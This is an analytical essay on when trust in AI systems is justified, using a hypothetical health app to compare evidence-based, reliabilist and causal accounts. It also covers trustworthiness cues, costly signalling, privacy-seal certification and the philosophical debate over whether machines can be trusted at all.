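Manzini and colleagues want evidence from the assistant's design, its developer's practices, and the third parties that oversee both. Most of this evidence concerns what developers and regulators should do, and users can check only part of it.

Developers should research how to make assistants safe, evaluate them throughout development, monitor them after release, and study how people interact with them. A user can read the developer's guidance on suitable and unsuitable uses and test some answers herself. If she checks 20 answers to common questions and all are correct, she has good evidence against serious inaccuracy, since an assistant with 85% accuracy would pass this test only about 4% of the time. But if one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, her 20 checks have a 98% chance of missing the problem. Ferrario makes the same point about security and fairness,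 because a user about to make a decision can't run thousands of attacks on a system or inspect the data behind it.

Manzini and colleagues give three reasons why good design is not enough. Large models can behave in ways their developers did not predict. Developers also can't foresee every situation in which people will use an assistant, such as two assistants competing for the same concert tickets. Finally, assistants collect sensitive information, so users also depend on how the company handles it.

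The second level is organisational practice. Developers can publish principles, set up internal review bodies, and have teams that did not build a system test it. They can also make claims precise enough for someone to prove false, and a user can look for these. "We never share your questions with advertisers" is better evidence than "We care about your privacy", because an investigator could catch the company breaking the first promise. The user can also find out how the company makes money. She usually can't tell whether the internal testers are free to deliver bad news, or whether the company keeps the staff responsible for engagement apart from those who design what affects users, as Lange recommends.

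Companies have misled the public before. Manzini and colleagues mention tobacco companies' statements about smoking and Volkswagen's emissions scandal. They add that a company improves its reputation as soon as it signs up to ethical commitments, but often suffers little if it breaks them. A published charter is therefore weak evidence unless the company would suffer for breaking it.

This is why they add a third level, governance by regulators, auditors, standards bodies and professional associations. A user can check whether a certificate appears in the issuer's register, which version of the app it covers, what the auditor tested and who paid for the audit. She can also find out whether there is anywhere she could complain. Much of this takes no technical knowledge. The auditor has access that she lacks, but she now has to judge the auditor's competence and alignment instead of the developer's.

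Oversight is also harder when several companies build one product. The health app's company may rent its model from another firm. That firm can't anticipate every use of the model, and the app's company can't inspect the model's inner workings. An audit of either company could miss a fault that appears only when the app and the model work together, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the resulting harm.

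Even evidence from all three levels leaves some uncertainty, and Manzini and colleagues don't settle how much evaluation is enough. Their account can therefore show that one user has better evidence than another, but not always whether either has enough to justify their trust.

### Four users under three accounts

Suppose four users ask the health app only about common complaints, and each trusts it to answer at least nine in ten questions correctly. The first trusts it because of its polished interface. The second carefully checked a certificate that turned out to be forged. The third had good evidence until the company updated the app. The fourth relies on a well-informed friend.

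| User's reason for trust | Causal account | Reliabilism | Evidence-based account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished interface, good app | Unwarranted | Justified if polished apps are usually good | Justified if he has reason to think so |
| Forged certificate, bad app | Unwarranted | Justified if her way of checking is usually right | Justified |
| Good report, then a silent update | Warranted at first, but fails to adjust | Justified if such changes are rare | Justified until she has reason to suspect a change |
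| Advice from a well-informed friend | Warranted if news of a fault would reach her | Justified if such advice is usually right | Justified if she has reason to rely on the friend |

The three accounts differ on whether a polished interface can justify trust. Jacovi and colleagues use it as their example of unwarranted trust. Suppose 50 of 100 health apps have polished interfaces, and 40 of those are good, compared with only 10 of the 50 plain ones. Someone who trusts every polished app is right 80% of the time, which a reliabilist might accept as justifying at least a confidence of 0.8. On the evidence-based account, he also needs some reason to think that polished apps are more likely to be good. If he trusts an app only because he likes how it looks, his trust is unjustified, however often polished apps turn out to be good.

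Those statistics can also change without his noticing. If new design tools gave all 100 apps a polished interface, only 50 of the polished apps would be good, and his habit would work no better than choosing at random. Technical training may not protect him. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust in models.

The second user's app answers only 60% of common questions correctly. She looked up the certificate's number on what appeared to be the laboratory's website, but the person who forged the certificate had also built the website. Her evidence supported her trust, so Manzini and colleagues would call her trust justified, though only in their first sense. On the causal account it is unwarranted, because the forger would have issued the same certificate whether the app was excellent or useless.

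For reliabilists, whether she is justified depends on how common such forgeries are. Suppose that 1,000 people check certificates as carefully as she did. If 10 of the certificates are forged, the method is reliable and she was unlucky. If 600 are forged, the method is unreliable and none of the 1,000 is justified, including the 400 whose certificates are genuine. On the evidence-based account, all 1,000 are justified as long as they have had no reason to suspect the forgeries. This is the sharpest disagreement in the table because it concerns people who have done everything they could.

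For the third user, when she learns of the update matters as much as when it happens. Suppose the company replaces the model with a worse one on 30 September and announces this on 15 October. For 15 days her evidence still justifies her trust, but her trust is no longer well-grounded. If the company had announced the change on 15 September, she could have looked for new evidence before the app got worse. Lange holds that a developer's duties include giving advance notice of important changes, an explanation and a reasonable transition period. Even without an announcement, a user who knows that companies often change their models should become less confident in an old report as the months pass.

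The fourth user's friend is a pharmacist who checks 50 of the app's answers every month. If the app's accuracy fell from 95% to 60%, the pharmacist would find about 30 correct answers instead of 47 or 48, and would warn the user. The user's trust in the app is therefore warranted, although she has never tested it. Jacovi and colleagues treat whether the pharmacist deserves to be trusted as a separate question about trust between people. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014) proposes a reliabilist account of how people can gain knowledge and justified belief by trusting a source, which fits this case well.

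On the evidence-based account, the user needs some reason to think that her pharmacist friend knows about medicines and wants what is good for her, which are again competence and alignment. If the user knows that the company pays the pharmacist for each new customer, the recommendation is weaker evidence. But people often can't say why they trust a friend. The encyclopedia mentions body language and complicated personal histories as reasons too subtle to list, and some philosophers prefer externalist theories such as reliabilism partly because of such reasons. The evidence-based account can accommodate such trust if it counts years of good advice as evidence even when the user can't recall each instance. A stricter version would leave hardly anyone justified in trusting a friend.

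### Blame, safety and adjustment

Much of the disagreement arises because the accounts address different questions about the same person. The evidence-based account is most useful for deciding whether a user has been careless. Reliabilism concerns whether her way of trusting usually turns out well, and the causal account concerns whether her trust would adjust if the system changed. It is consistent to say that the woman with the forged certificate was not careless and that her trust would not adjust to a change in the app, whether or not her way of trusting usually turns out well.

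A person can be blameless for trusting a system without having good evidence for that trust. A feverish man who downloads the first health app he finds at three in the morning may have no evidence that it works, but few people would blame him for trusting it.

Reliabilism and the evidence-based account still conflict, since both are theories of when a belief is justified. If 600 of 1,000 certificates are forged, they can't both be right about whether the people who checked carefully were justified in their trust. The encyclopedia's main objection to externalist theories is that they don't require people to have good reasons of their own, even for trust that makes them seriously vulnerable. Ferrario concedes that his account shares the usual limitations of such theories. The evidence-based account avoids this objection, but it allows trust to be justified even when the method behind it fails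 most of the time.

Which account is more useful depends on who has to act. A user deciding whether to trust the app has to go by her evidence, because she knows nothing about the forgery rate. A regulator can investigate that rate, and should care more about it than whether users had good reasons. All 600 people with forged certificates may be blameless, but they could still be getting bad medical advice, and telling them to be more careful wouldn't help.

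## The view that good trust depends on truthful and relevant cues

The people who checked the forged certificates reasoned well from false evidence. Some researchers therefore study what makes a cue good and how a good cue can still mislead a user.

Users need cues because they cannot observe trustworthiness itself, and neither can the health app's company. Testing the app on 1,000 questions shows how it answered those questions, but not how accurate it will be on the ones people ask next month. Schlicker and colleagues compare this with judging personality. People cannot see how extraverted a stranger is, so they go by signs such as talkativeness and colourful clothes, some of which are better guides than others.

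### How cues reach users

Liao and Sundar describe the path from a system to a user's judgement in a scheme called MATCH. The letters stand for the *model*, the *affordances* of the system (the features that show users what it offers), *trustworthiness cues*, and *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. The path begins with what the model is really like: its ability, the intentions behind it, and the soundness of its process. Three channels then carry cues about these attributes to the user:

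- *Output* is what the system produces. The health app's answers are cues to its ability, at least for someone who can tell whether they are right.
- *Transparency* covers information about the model, such as accuracy figures, explanations of particular answers, and documents on how the company built and reviewed it.
- *Interaction* covers how people use the system, including its visual design, its settings, and comments from other users.

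Liao and Sundar treat transparency as a way to communicate how trustworthy a system is, rather than as a reason in itself to trust it. For example, if a company openly reports that its app is 50% accurate on rare conditions, people with those conditions should trust the app less.

The interaction channel affects trust more than engineers might expect. Liao and Sundar cite a survey of 2,500 people about how they judge websites. Respondents mentioned the "design look" more often than any other cue.

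Users who receive a cue can examine it carefully or apply a rule of thumb, such as "official approval means it's good". Careful examination takes ability and motivation. A patient may lack the medical knowledge to assess an explanation, while a doctor with the knowledge may be too busy to read it.

### Rules of thumb about trust

Liao and Sundar collect many such rules from earlier research. Applied to the health app, some of them would work like this:

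| Rule of thumb | What a user might think | When it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | "An official body approved it, so it's safe" | The body checked only privacy |
| Machine | "Computers make fewer mistakes than people" | The question is about a rare condition |
| Explainability | "It gives reasons, so it must know" | The reasons are bad |
| Confirmation | "It agrees with me, so it's good" | The user knows little about medicine |
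| Bandwagon | "Millions of people use it" | They use it because it is free |
| Control | "It lets me choose my settings, so the company means well" | The company sells the data anyway |

Liao and Sundar call a rule *unfounded* if there is little evidence for it or it is unlikely to hold. This is close to reliabilism, since it judges a rule by whether it usually leads to the right answer. The same rule may be founded for one person and unfounded for another, and they give the confirmation rule as an example.

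For example, suppose the app correctly answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and a doctor would get 95% of them right by herself. If their errors are independent, then when they agree on an answer, the chance that it is right rises from 80% to almost 99%. For a patient who would get 55% right, agreement raises the chance only to 83%, but the patient may feel as reassured as the doctor.

Liao and Sundar want designers to make rules of thumb work better rather than abolish them, because nobody can examine everything. For example, people tend to give too much weight to their first encounter with something, so a designer could show an app's accuracy when someone first opens it.

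They apply the scheme to an imagined app, HealthChecker, which suggests diagnoses from a list of symptoms. It has two typical users: Eric, a patient who likes new technology but knows little about medicine or AI, and Jessie, a cautious family doctor. Jessie can compare a suggested diagnosis with her own, so they rate the suggestions as likely to give her an accurate idea of the app. Eric can't do this, and may trust the suggestions because they come from a machine or match his own guess. But if the app shows him Jessie's comments on its diagnoses, he can rely on her judgement, so they rate that cue highly for him.

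The two researchers based these ratings on earlier studies and their own reasoning, not on a test of a real app. The ratings still show why a company has to say who a cue is good for. Adding explanations to HealthChecker could help doctors but lead patients to overtrust it.

### Three conditions for a warranted cue

Liao and Sundar call a cue *warranted* if it meets three conditions. *Truthfulness* requires that its maker not intend it to deceive. *Relevance* requires that it reflect the model's ability, the model's process or the intentions behind the model. *Calibration* requires that it lead its intended users to judge those attributes accurately. Some cues fail only one of these conditions, but they are not easy to find.

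Suppose the health app's company measures the app's overall accuracy at 86% but advertises 91%, hoping to fool people. Users have learned that advertisers exaggerate, so they subtract five points and arrive at 86%. If the app's accuracy fell to 80%, the company would advertise 85% and users would believe 80%. The advertised figure is relevant and users form an accurate belief, but the figure fails the truthfulness condition.

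The blue screen is an irrelevant cue. The company chose the colour because its founder likes blue, not to deceive anyone. Suppose users who ask only about common complaints find it reassuring and so expect 95% of their answers to be right. That expectation happens to be accurate, but the colour has nothing to do with the app's accuracy.

This example works only if calibration means a match at one moment. Liao and Sundar also describe a stricter test from Jacovi and colleagues, which measures trust before and after a change to the model. The blue screen and any other irrelevant cue would fail that test too. Relevance is still useful as a separate condition because a designer can see that a colour is irrelevant without running an experiment. Liao and Sundar suggest making such cues less prominent while users are forming their opinion, or telling users that the design comes from a template.

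An honest explanation can still leave users with too much or too little trust in a system. Suppose a medical app correctly lists the symptoms that most influenced each answer. A doctor may notice that the app ignored an important symptom, but a patient who can't assess the list may conclude that the app is accurate just because it gave one. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a paper on what users infer from an assistant's interface, likewise distinguishes between having an explanation and having a useful one.

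Experiments on calibration are expensive, so Liao and Sundar offer designers a quicker way to assess cues. A cue will probably lead to accurate judgements if its intended users are able and willing to examine it carefully, or if it doesn't trigger an unfounded rule of thumb.

### Honest figures that are out of date

A cue meets the truthfulness condition if its maker doesn't intend to deceive, even if the cue is false. Suppose the company tested the app's accuracy in January and published the result, 86%. An update in September lowered the accuracy to 60%, but nobody has tested the app since, and the old figure is still on the website. The figure meets the condition because the company doesn't intend to deceive anyone. It is also relevant, since it is about accuracy.

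The figure fails on calibration, because people who read it now overestimate the app by 26 points. The designer's shortcut would not reveal the problem, since it detects faults in how users think. A doctor who reads the figure carefully and understands it perfectly has made no such mistake, so the shortcut would predict that her judgement is accurate.

A condition about intent also gives the company a reason not to test the app again, since it counts as truthful as long as it doesn't know the old figure is wrong. If it retested the app, found 60% and left the old figure up, it would be deceiving people.

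A true statement can also be deceptive, and so fail the truthfulness condition. For example, the company might advertise "95% correct on common questions" on a forum for people with rare diseases, hoping that they will overlook the word "common". The maker's intent matters when deciding whom to blame, but users also need the cue to be true when they read it. Liao and Sundar's list would be better with this requirement as a fourth condition. Schlicker and colleagues suggest meeting it by giving cues such as performance figures an "expiration" date.

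### Where a judgement goes wrong

Schlicker and colleagues' Trustworthiness Assessment Model is more useful for finding out why a particular user is mistaken. It adapts a theory by the psychologist David Funder about how accurately people judge one another's personalities. In the model, accuracy depends on four factors. The system's cues have to be *relevant*, meaning that they correlate strongly with its actual trustworthiness, and *available* to the user. The user then has to *detect* the cues and *use* them, giving each the right weight.

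Any of the four factors could explain why the man with the rare blood disorder expects too much of the app:

| Factor | What might have happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The app's page shows only how many people have downloaded it | Showing test results |
| Availability | The company knows that the app gets 50% of rare questions right, but keeps this to itself | Publishing the figure |
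| Detection | The figure is behind a pale grey link that he never opens | Putting the figure next to the answers |
| Use | He reads the figure but gives more weight to the dozen correct answers he got about colds and sprains | Explaining that those answers say little about blood disorders |

The last row resembles a pattern that Schlicker and colleagues report from earlier research, in which a few personal experiences influence lay people more than large-scale tests do. Users also seem to give more weight to errors they see early than to later ones.

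Improving one factor may achieve little if the others stay the same. Suppose half of all health apps publish their accuracy on rare questions, 30% of users notice the figure where it exists, and 60% of those interpret it correctly. If these proportions are independent, only 9% of users learn how accurate their app is on rare questions. A law that made every app publish the figure would raise this to 18%. Making the existing figures so prominent that 90% of users noticed them would raise it to 27%.

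People also look for different cues because they want different things. Schlicker and colleagues imagine Alice, who cares about data privacy and reads the terms and conditions, and Bob, who cares less and accepts them without reading. So even if a company puts a cue in the same place for everyone, only some users may detect it.

Schlicker and colleagues also distinguish accurate judgements from justified ones. They consider a judgement justified if the user made appropriate use of the available cues that he detected. If the company hid the 50% figure, the man's judgement could be wrong but justified, and they warn against accusing such a user of badly calibrated trust. This view agrees with the evidence-based account and is just as lenient towards users who avoid looking for bad news.

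Researchers can also apply the four factors to beliefs narrower than trustworthiness. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) compares how students and employees see their university's chatbot and ChatGPT. It extends the factors to users' perceptions generally, such as how often they think a chatbot makes things up.

The model doesn't cover how users combine several cues into one judgement, which Schlicker and colleagues consider an open empirical question. They also acknowledge that people may not know which cues influenced them. A researcher who finds that a user overtrusts an app may therefore struggle to tell whether the user missed a warning or saw it and discounted it. They suggest tracking eye movements, which could at least show whether the user looked at the warning.

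### When one judgement becomes the next cue

Most people judge a system partly by what others think of it. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish *primary cues*, which come directly from the system, from *secondary cues*, which come from someone else's judgement of it. For example, a designer's summary of test results is a secondary cue for a certifier. The certificate is then a secondary cue for a hospital manager, and the manager's enthusiasm is one for the staff. Cues can also pass from users to designers. A user's bug report may lower the designer's opinion of the system and lead her to improve it.

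Secondary cues save a lot of work, but each person who passes one on may leave something out. Suppose an engineer finds that the health app gets 95% of common questions and 50% of rare ones right. For brevity, she tells the certifier only that its overall accuracy is 86%. The certifier, who requires 85%, issues a certificate. A clinic manager sees it and recommends the app to the doctors, and one of them recommends it to the man with the blood disorder. Nobody has lied, and everyone after the engineer has judged reasonably from what they were given, but none of them knew the app's accuracy on rare questions, which was the one fact that mattered to this patient.

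The people in such a chain may also mean different things by "trustworthy". The certifier wants good overall accuracy, the manager wants to reduce the clinic's workload, and the patient wants correct answers about his blood. Schlicker and colleagues argue that a "trustworthy AI" label should therefore come with a summary of the standards behind it. Otherwise users may assume the label covers whatever they care about.

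Several secondary cues can look like more evidence than they are when they share a source. Suppose half of all health apps are good, and a laboratory test correctly classifies 80% of good apps and 80% of bad ones. If an app passes one test, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 80%. If it passes four independent tests, the chance rises to 99.6%. But a patient who hears about the app from a certificate, a manager, a doctor and a newspaper may be hearing about the same test four times, and then the chance is still 80%.

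Someone who relies on a secondary cue has to judge its source as well as the system. Schlicker and colleagues note that sources may deceive people, pass on their own mistakes, or have to keep some information confidential. A user at the end of a long chain can rarely check all of this, so cues that dishonest people find hard to produce would help.

### Do expensive cues keep sellers honest?

Liao and Sundar propose that the AI industry favour *expensive* cues, meaning cues that require a substantial investment, such as money, time or infrastructure, before users will believe them. They don't count an accuracy figure as expensive, because a company can copy it from its own test results. Their expensive cues include thorough documentation, certification by an established review board, a good record of audits, and features that let users customise the system.

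The idea comes from theories of costly signalling, which explain how people and animals communicate reliably when they have reasons to deceive. A classic version is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, so they may use education as a sign. Spence shows that this works only if education costs productive people less than unproductive ones, counting effort as well as money. Otherwise everyone will get the same amount of education, and employers will learn nothing from it.

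In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so they don't get the education. More productive workers spend 0.75 to earn the extra 1, so they do. The employer's belief that workers with this much education are more productive therefore turns out to be correct.

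Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would separate the two groups, so raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 units would cost each productive worker another 0.4 without giving the employer any new information. A signal needs to be expensive enough to deter people who lack the quality it is meant to show, but any expense beyond that is wasted.

The same reasoning applies to a certificate for AI systems. Suppose certification is worth 10 to a seller because it attracts customers who believe in the certificate.

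| Cost for a good system | Cost for a bad system | Who gets certified | What users learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | Good systems only | Which systems are good |
| 4 | 4 | Everyone | Nothing |
| 12 | 12 | No one | Nothing |

The certificate in the second row costs good systems as much as the one in the first, but it is useless. Once users noticed that bad systems had it too, it would no longer be worth 10. Raising its cost for everyone, as in the third row, doesn't help.

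A fair test can create the difference in the first row. Suppose each attempt costs 4, a good system always passes, and a bad one passes one time in three. The seller of a bad system would need three attempts on average, at a total cost of 12.

Liao and Sundar mention this difference when they introduce the theory, writing that a reliable signal requires an investment that those with less of a quality could not make. But their definition of an expensive cue omits this condition and counts any investment. In the HealthChecker example, the company sets up an internal review board and shows users its certification. Liao and Sundar rate this cue as fairly expensive and think that users who respect authority will be right to rely on it. Yet a company with a bad app could appoint a board just as easily, and perhaps choose members who would approve anything. The cue would then belong in the second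 row of the table.

Biologists have had a similar debate about animal signals. Amotz Zahavi's 1975 *handicap principle* holds that signals such as a peacock's plumage are honest because they are costly. Penn and Számadó (2019) reject it in *The Handicap Principle*. They report that costs to honest signallers are neither sufficient nor necessary to keep signals honest, and that differences in costs or benefits can do so instead. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues make the same case with mathematical models in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*.

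The certificate that costs every seller 4 would distinguish good systems from bad ones if it were worth enough to sellers of good systems and too little to sellers of bad ones. Suppose it is still worth 10 to the seller of a good system, whose new customers stay for years, but only 3 to the seller of a bad one, whose customers leave after the first few wrong answers. Only the good system's seller would then pay for it.

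A guarantee can be an honest signal even if it costs the company almost nothing. Suppose the maker of a health app promises to pay $1 for every wrong answer that a pharmacist confirms. Over 1,000 common questions, the company would pay $50 if its app were 95% accurate, while a rival whose app was 60% accurate would pay $400. If the promise brings in $200 of new business, only the company with the more accurate app would profit from making it. A company whose app made no mistakes would pay nothing, and its promise would still be evidence that the app is accurate.

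### Two seals with similar prices

Website seals offer a partial test of whether price keeps certificates truthful. In the early 2000s, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine sold privacy seals that companies could display on their sites. Their top fees were similar, at $7,999 and $7,000 a year, but TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' self-assessments, while BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, first derives the rule that a seal should raise a rational user's confidence in a site only if good sites get the seal more often than bad ones do. He then compares the seals with results from SiteAdvisor, a company that automatically tested sites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

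| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

A user who trusted sites more because of TRUSTe's seal would have done worse than one who ignored it. The seal cost money, but bad sites could still get it, and they had more to gain than good sites from looking respectable. The result for BBBOnLine is weaker because only three of its sites failed, so the difference could be due to chance.

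TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an early version appeared. It called its process rigorous and wrote that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. These claims are compatible with Edelman's figures, because a process can reject some applicants and still attract bad ones. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor did not test what TRUSTe certified, since a site could follow its privacy policy and still send hundreds of emails a week. Edelman replies that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. Schlicker and colleagues fear that users will misunderstand a "trustworthy AI" label in the same way.

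Edelman suggests that a misleading seal can survive because some users are slow to learn to ignore it. Reputable companies founded TRUSTe, and by his measure none of the 28 sites it had certified by January 1998 were untrustworthy. By January 2006, it had certified 1,554 sites, and 3.4% of them were untrustworthy. The early members had given the seal a reputation that later ones could exploit. The trend is approximate because he had to judge past members by how their sites behaved when he tested them.

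### When imitation gets cheaper

Companies' claims about themselves can also be honest if they would lose enough by lying. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) models an online market in which sellers may either grade their own goods or pay for outside certification. Dishonest grading damages a seller's reputation, but this keeps bad sellers honest only when the value at stake is below a threshold. Outside certification can work above the threshold because, in the model, bad sellers cannot get it however much they pay. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) reaches a similar condition for AI agents that advertise their abilities to potential callers. Their claims separate good agents from bad ones only if an agent would lose more by keeping up a false claim than it would gain.

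These costs can change. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) argues that an act can serve as a signal only if faking it would leave the faker worse off overall, and that AI has made many things easier to fake. Liao and Sundar's 2022 list includes thorough documentation, which at the time took skilled people a long time to write. A company can now have a language model write a hundred polished pages about a bad app in an afternoon. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) analyses how such help changes the cost of imitation, and shows that good and bad senders can end up choosing the same signal. The length and polish of documentation are now much weaker evidence, but it can still be a useful cue if it contains something an outsider can check, such as a test result in a laboratory's public register.

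### Small companies

Liao and Sundar worry that expensive cues could push small companies out of the market. The certificate that costs a good system 4 and a bad one 12 is worth 10 to a company of average size, but it might be worth only 2 to a company with a fifth as many customers. That company would not pay 4 for it, even if its app were excellent. A company with twice the average number of customers might value the certificate at 20 and would pay 12 to have a bad app certified. Users who relied on the certificate would then be selecting apps by the size of the company rather than by quality.

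Setting the fee in proportion to a company's number of customers would solve both problems. If each attempt cost 40% of what the certificate was worth to the seller, the small company would pay 0.8 for a certificate worth 2, and the large one would need to spend an average of 24 to get a bad app certified, more than the 20 it would gain. A flat discount would not work, because if the fee for an attempt fell from 4 to 3, a company of average size could get a bad app certified for an average of 9 and gain 10.

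The certifier would still have to cover its costs, and testing a small company's app takes about as much work as testing a large company's. Either the large companies or the public would have to pay the difference.

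## The views that reject matched trust as the aim

The accounts so far disagree about what justifies trust in an AI system, but they all assume that people can trust such a system and should do so as far as it is trustworthy. Some philosophers reject the first assumption because they think people can trust only other people and the organisations they run. Other critics reject the second because they think matching trust to trustworthiness makes sense for simple decisions but distracts researchers from harder ones.

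### A thief and a patient

In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley compares two people who depend on someone else. Stan, a thief, has watched Jane, a wealthy homeowner, leave her house at nine every Monday for a month and return at seven. He plans to burgle the house next Monday and relies on her to keep to her routine. Brendan has a painful chronic illness that Dr Smith has managed for 15 years. When the pain gets worse, he makes an appointment, confident that she will find a way to relieve it. Stan's evidence may be as good as Brendan's, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane in the way Brendan trusts Dr Smith.

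Philosophers explain the difference between trust and reliance in two main ways. On one view, Brendan expects goodwill. He thinks Dr Smith will help him partly because he is counting on her, while Jane has no idea that Stan is counting on her. On the other view, Brendan thinks that Dr Smith ought to help him, and could blame her if she neglected him. Stan could hardly blame Jane for staying home with a cold. An AI system has no goodwill and nobody can sensibly blame it, so on both views a patient can rely on it but not trust it. Hatherley compares this reliance to being sure that the sun will rise in the east.

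*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) sets out the argument in more detail. If A trusts B to do something, then A is confident that B will do it, believes B is competent, and is vulnerable to what B does. A may also feel betrayed if B fails, and expects B to act out of goodwill or a commitment to A. An AI system can meet the conditions about confidence, competence and vulnerability, but it can't betray anyone and has neither goodwill nor commitments. Some theories leave out betrayal and motives and treat trust as a rational prediction of what the other party will do. Ryan thinks these theories describe reliance rather than trust.

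He supports this with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well, but only because he fears legal penalties. The women can predict his good behavior and rely on it. But they don't trust him, and if he lapsed he would disappoint them without betraying them. A theory that treats trust as prediction would have to say that they trust him.

The example shows that motives matter to one familiar kind of trust, but not that this is the only kind. Most research on users defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and the women might well have that willingness. To that extent, the dispute is about what "trust" means. Ryan's argument depends on whether a system can feel anything or be held responsible for what it does. He was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and today's assistants do far more, but a wider range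 of skills would not by itself refute his argument.

### Who answers for a failure

The critics care about the word because they fear it moves responsibility away from the people who make AI systems. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its software, Ryan thinks it would be absurd for the manufacturer to reply that the car made its own decision. Calling the car trustworthy makes that reply sound more reasonable, because it suggests the car can be at fault. He recommends the term "reliable AI" and would keep "trust" for companies and the people in them. In his example, users of the auction site eBay rely on its algorithms to work but trust the company to protect them from fraud.

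Durán and Pozzi (2025) report similar worries in their survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson expects malicious companies to escape liability by blaming their software's autonomy. DeCamp and Tilburt, who write about medicine, fear that patients will think less of their physicians if people treat a machine's accuracy as a reason for moral trust.

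Some evidence suggests that AI makes people feel less responsible. Everett and colleagues cite a study in which people made more errors in simulated flight tasks with recommendations from an AI system than without them. In another study, people who had help from AI felt less responsible for their decisions in a simulated drone strike. But these results concern the people using a system, whereas Ryan's worry is about its makers, and they don't show that the word "trustworthy" has any effect. Researchers could test this by describing the same fatal misdiagnosis to two groups, calling the system "trustworthy" for one and "reliable" for the other, and asking how much the company should pay. Everett and colleagues also cite work in linguistics which found that when people use a familiar word in a new way, they tend to carry over parts of its usual meaning. This makes the critics' fear plausible,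 but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

### A different kind of trust for machines

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, agree that current AI systems have no motives or moral obligations. They deny that this makes "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, a charge made by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who helped write the European Commission's guidelines on the subject. The charge assumes that trust in a machine must work like trust in a person. Zanotti and colleagues instead propose two separate notions of trust that share a core. Both require more than reliability, and both give people some guarantee when they are vulnerable and can't be sure what will happen.

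They illustrate the guarantee with someone who climbs an old, rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. Jessie might get distracted, but has a moral obligation not to let go on purpose. With AI, the extra guarantee comes from features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. The European guidelines list seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and accuracy falls under only one of them, technical robustness and safety. Suppose a system for detecting skin cancer has done very well in tests that included few patients with dark skin. Zanotti and colleagues want a broader word than "reliable" for what this system lacks.

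A critic could answer that "reliable" is broad enough if people say what a system is reliable *for*. A system can be reliable at detecting cancer in light skin, at detecting it in dark skin, or at keeping records private, just as it can have several contracts. Zanotti and colleagues consider a proposal of this kind, which would include ethical requirements in reliance. They object that it would encourage people to treat ethics as a technical problem for designers, and that reliance hardly captures risk and vulnerability. But people could make the first mistake just as easily when talking about trustworthy AI. The second objection also seems wrong, because Stan is only relying on Jane, yet he could go to prison if she comes home early.

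Jessie's obligation also differs from a system's fairness because Jessie can think about the obligation and hold on tighter as a result. A classifier's fairness is a pattern in its results, which someone has to test in the same way as its accuracy. Zanotti and colleagues have shown that using the word "trust" for machines isn't contradictory, but the guarantee they describe depends on the people who design, test and oversee the system.

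### Obligations that come from a function

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) try to find obligations in the machine itself. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, which a person can have without goodwill. On their account, an AI system's obligations come from its function, in the same sense that a heart is supposed to pump blood and a washing machine is supposed to wash.

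A *design function* comes from what the designers intended. An *etiological function* comes from history. For example, hearts have the function of pumping blood because doing so benefited our ancestors, which helps explain why hearts still exist. A knife's function of cutting comes from both design and history.

When a system's design and history conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to its history. They imagine a system for diagnosing cancer whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works exactly as designed, yet nobody would call it as trustworthy as one that finds them. They explain this by saying that diagnostic systems continue to exist because they recognise tumours, so this one fails to do what its kind is supposed to do.

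Their account can also explain why different systems need different qualities. A credit-scoring system should be able to explain its scores, because someone refused a mortgage needs to know how to improve her chances. A diagnostic system may not need to explain itself to patients, who might not understand a complicated diagnosis however much explanation they received.

History is a doubtful source of obligations, however. Suppose that most health apps stay in business by selling users' questions to advertisers. Those sales would help explain why health apps continue to exist, so an app that kept the questions private might seem to be failing to fulfil its function. Simion and Kelp could reply that only benefits to users count, but they would then need a further reason for preferring users to shareholders, and the obligations would rest mostly on that reason rather than on history. A completely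 new kind of system has no history, which leaves only its designers' intentions, and the cancer example shows that those aren't enough.

Even if the account succeeds, it doesn't give the critics everything they ask for. Nobody blames a blunt knife for failing to do what it is supposed to do, whereas Hatherley's patient has an expectation of his doctor that could justify blame. One way to give users someone to blame is to place the obligation on the system's makers. Durán and Pozzi describe a proposal by the philosopher Philip Nickel in which a doctor who lets a system answer some clinical question trusts its developers *through* the system. They object that this leaves it unclear whom or what the doctor trusts. Margit Sutrop answers that trust in AI is always trust in the people and institutions behind it. Durán and Pozzi reply that developers can't foresee everything a system will do once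 it learns from new data. That is a fair point about prediction, but people often hold a company responsible for a product even when it didn't foresee the exact failures.

### What the concept allows and what people do

Manzini and colleagues argue that uncertainty is enough for people to speak of trust. This would be a simpler defence, but it doesn't separate trust from reliance, since Stan can't be certain that Jane will go out.

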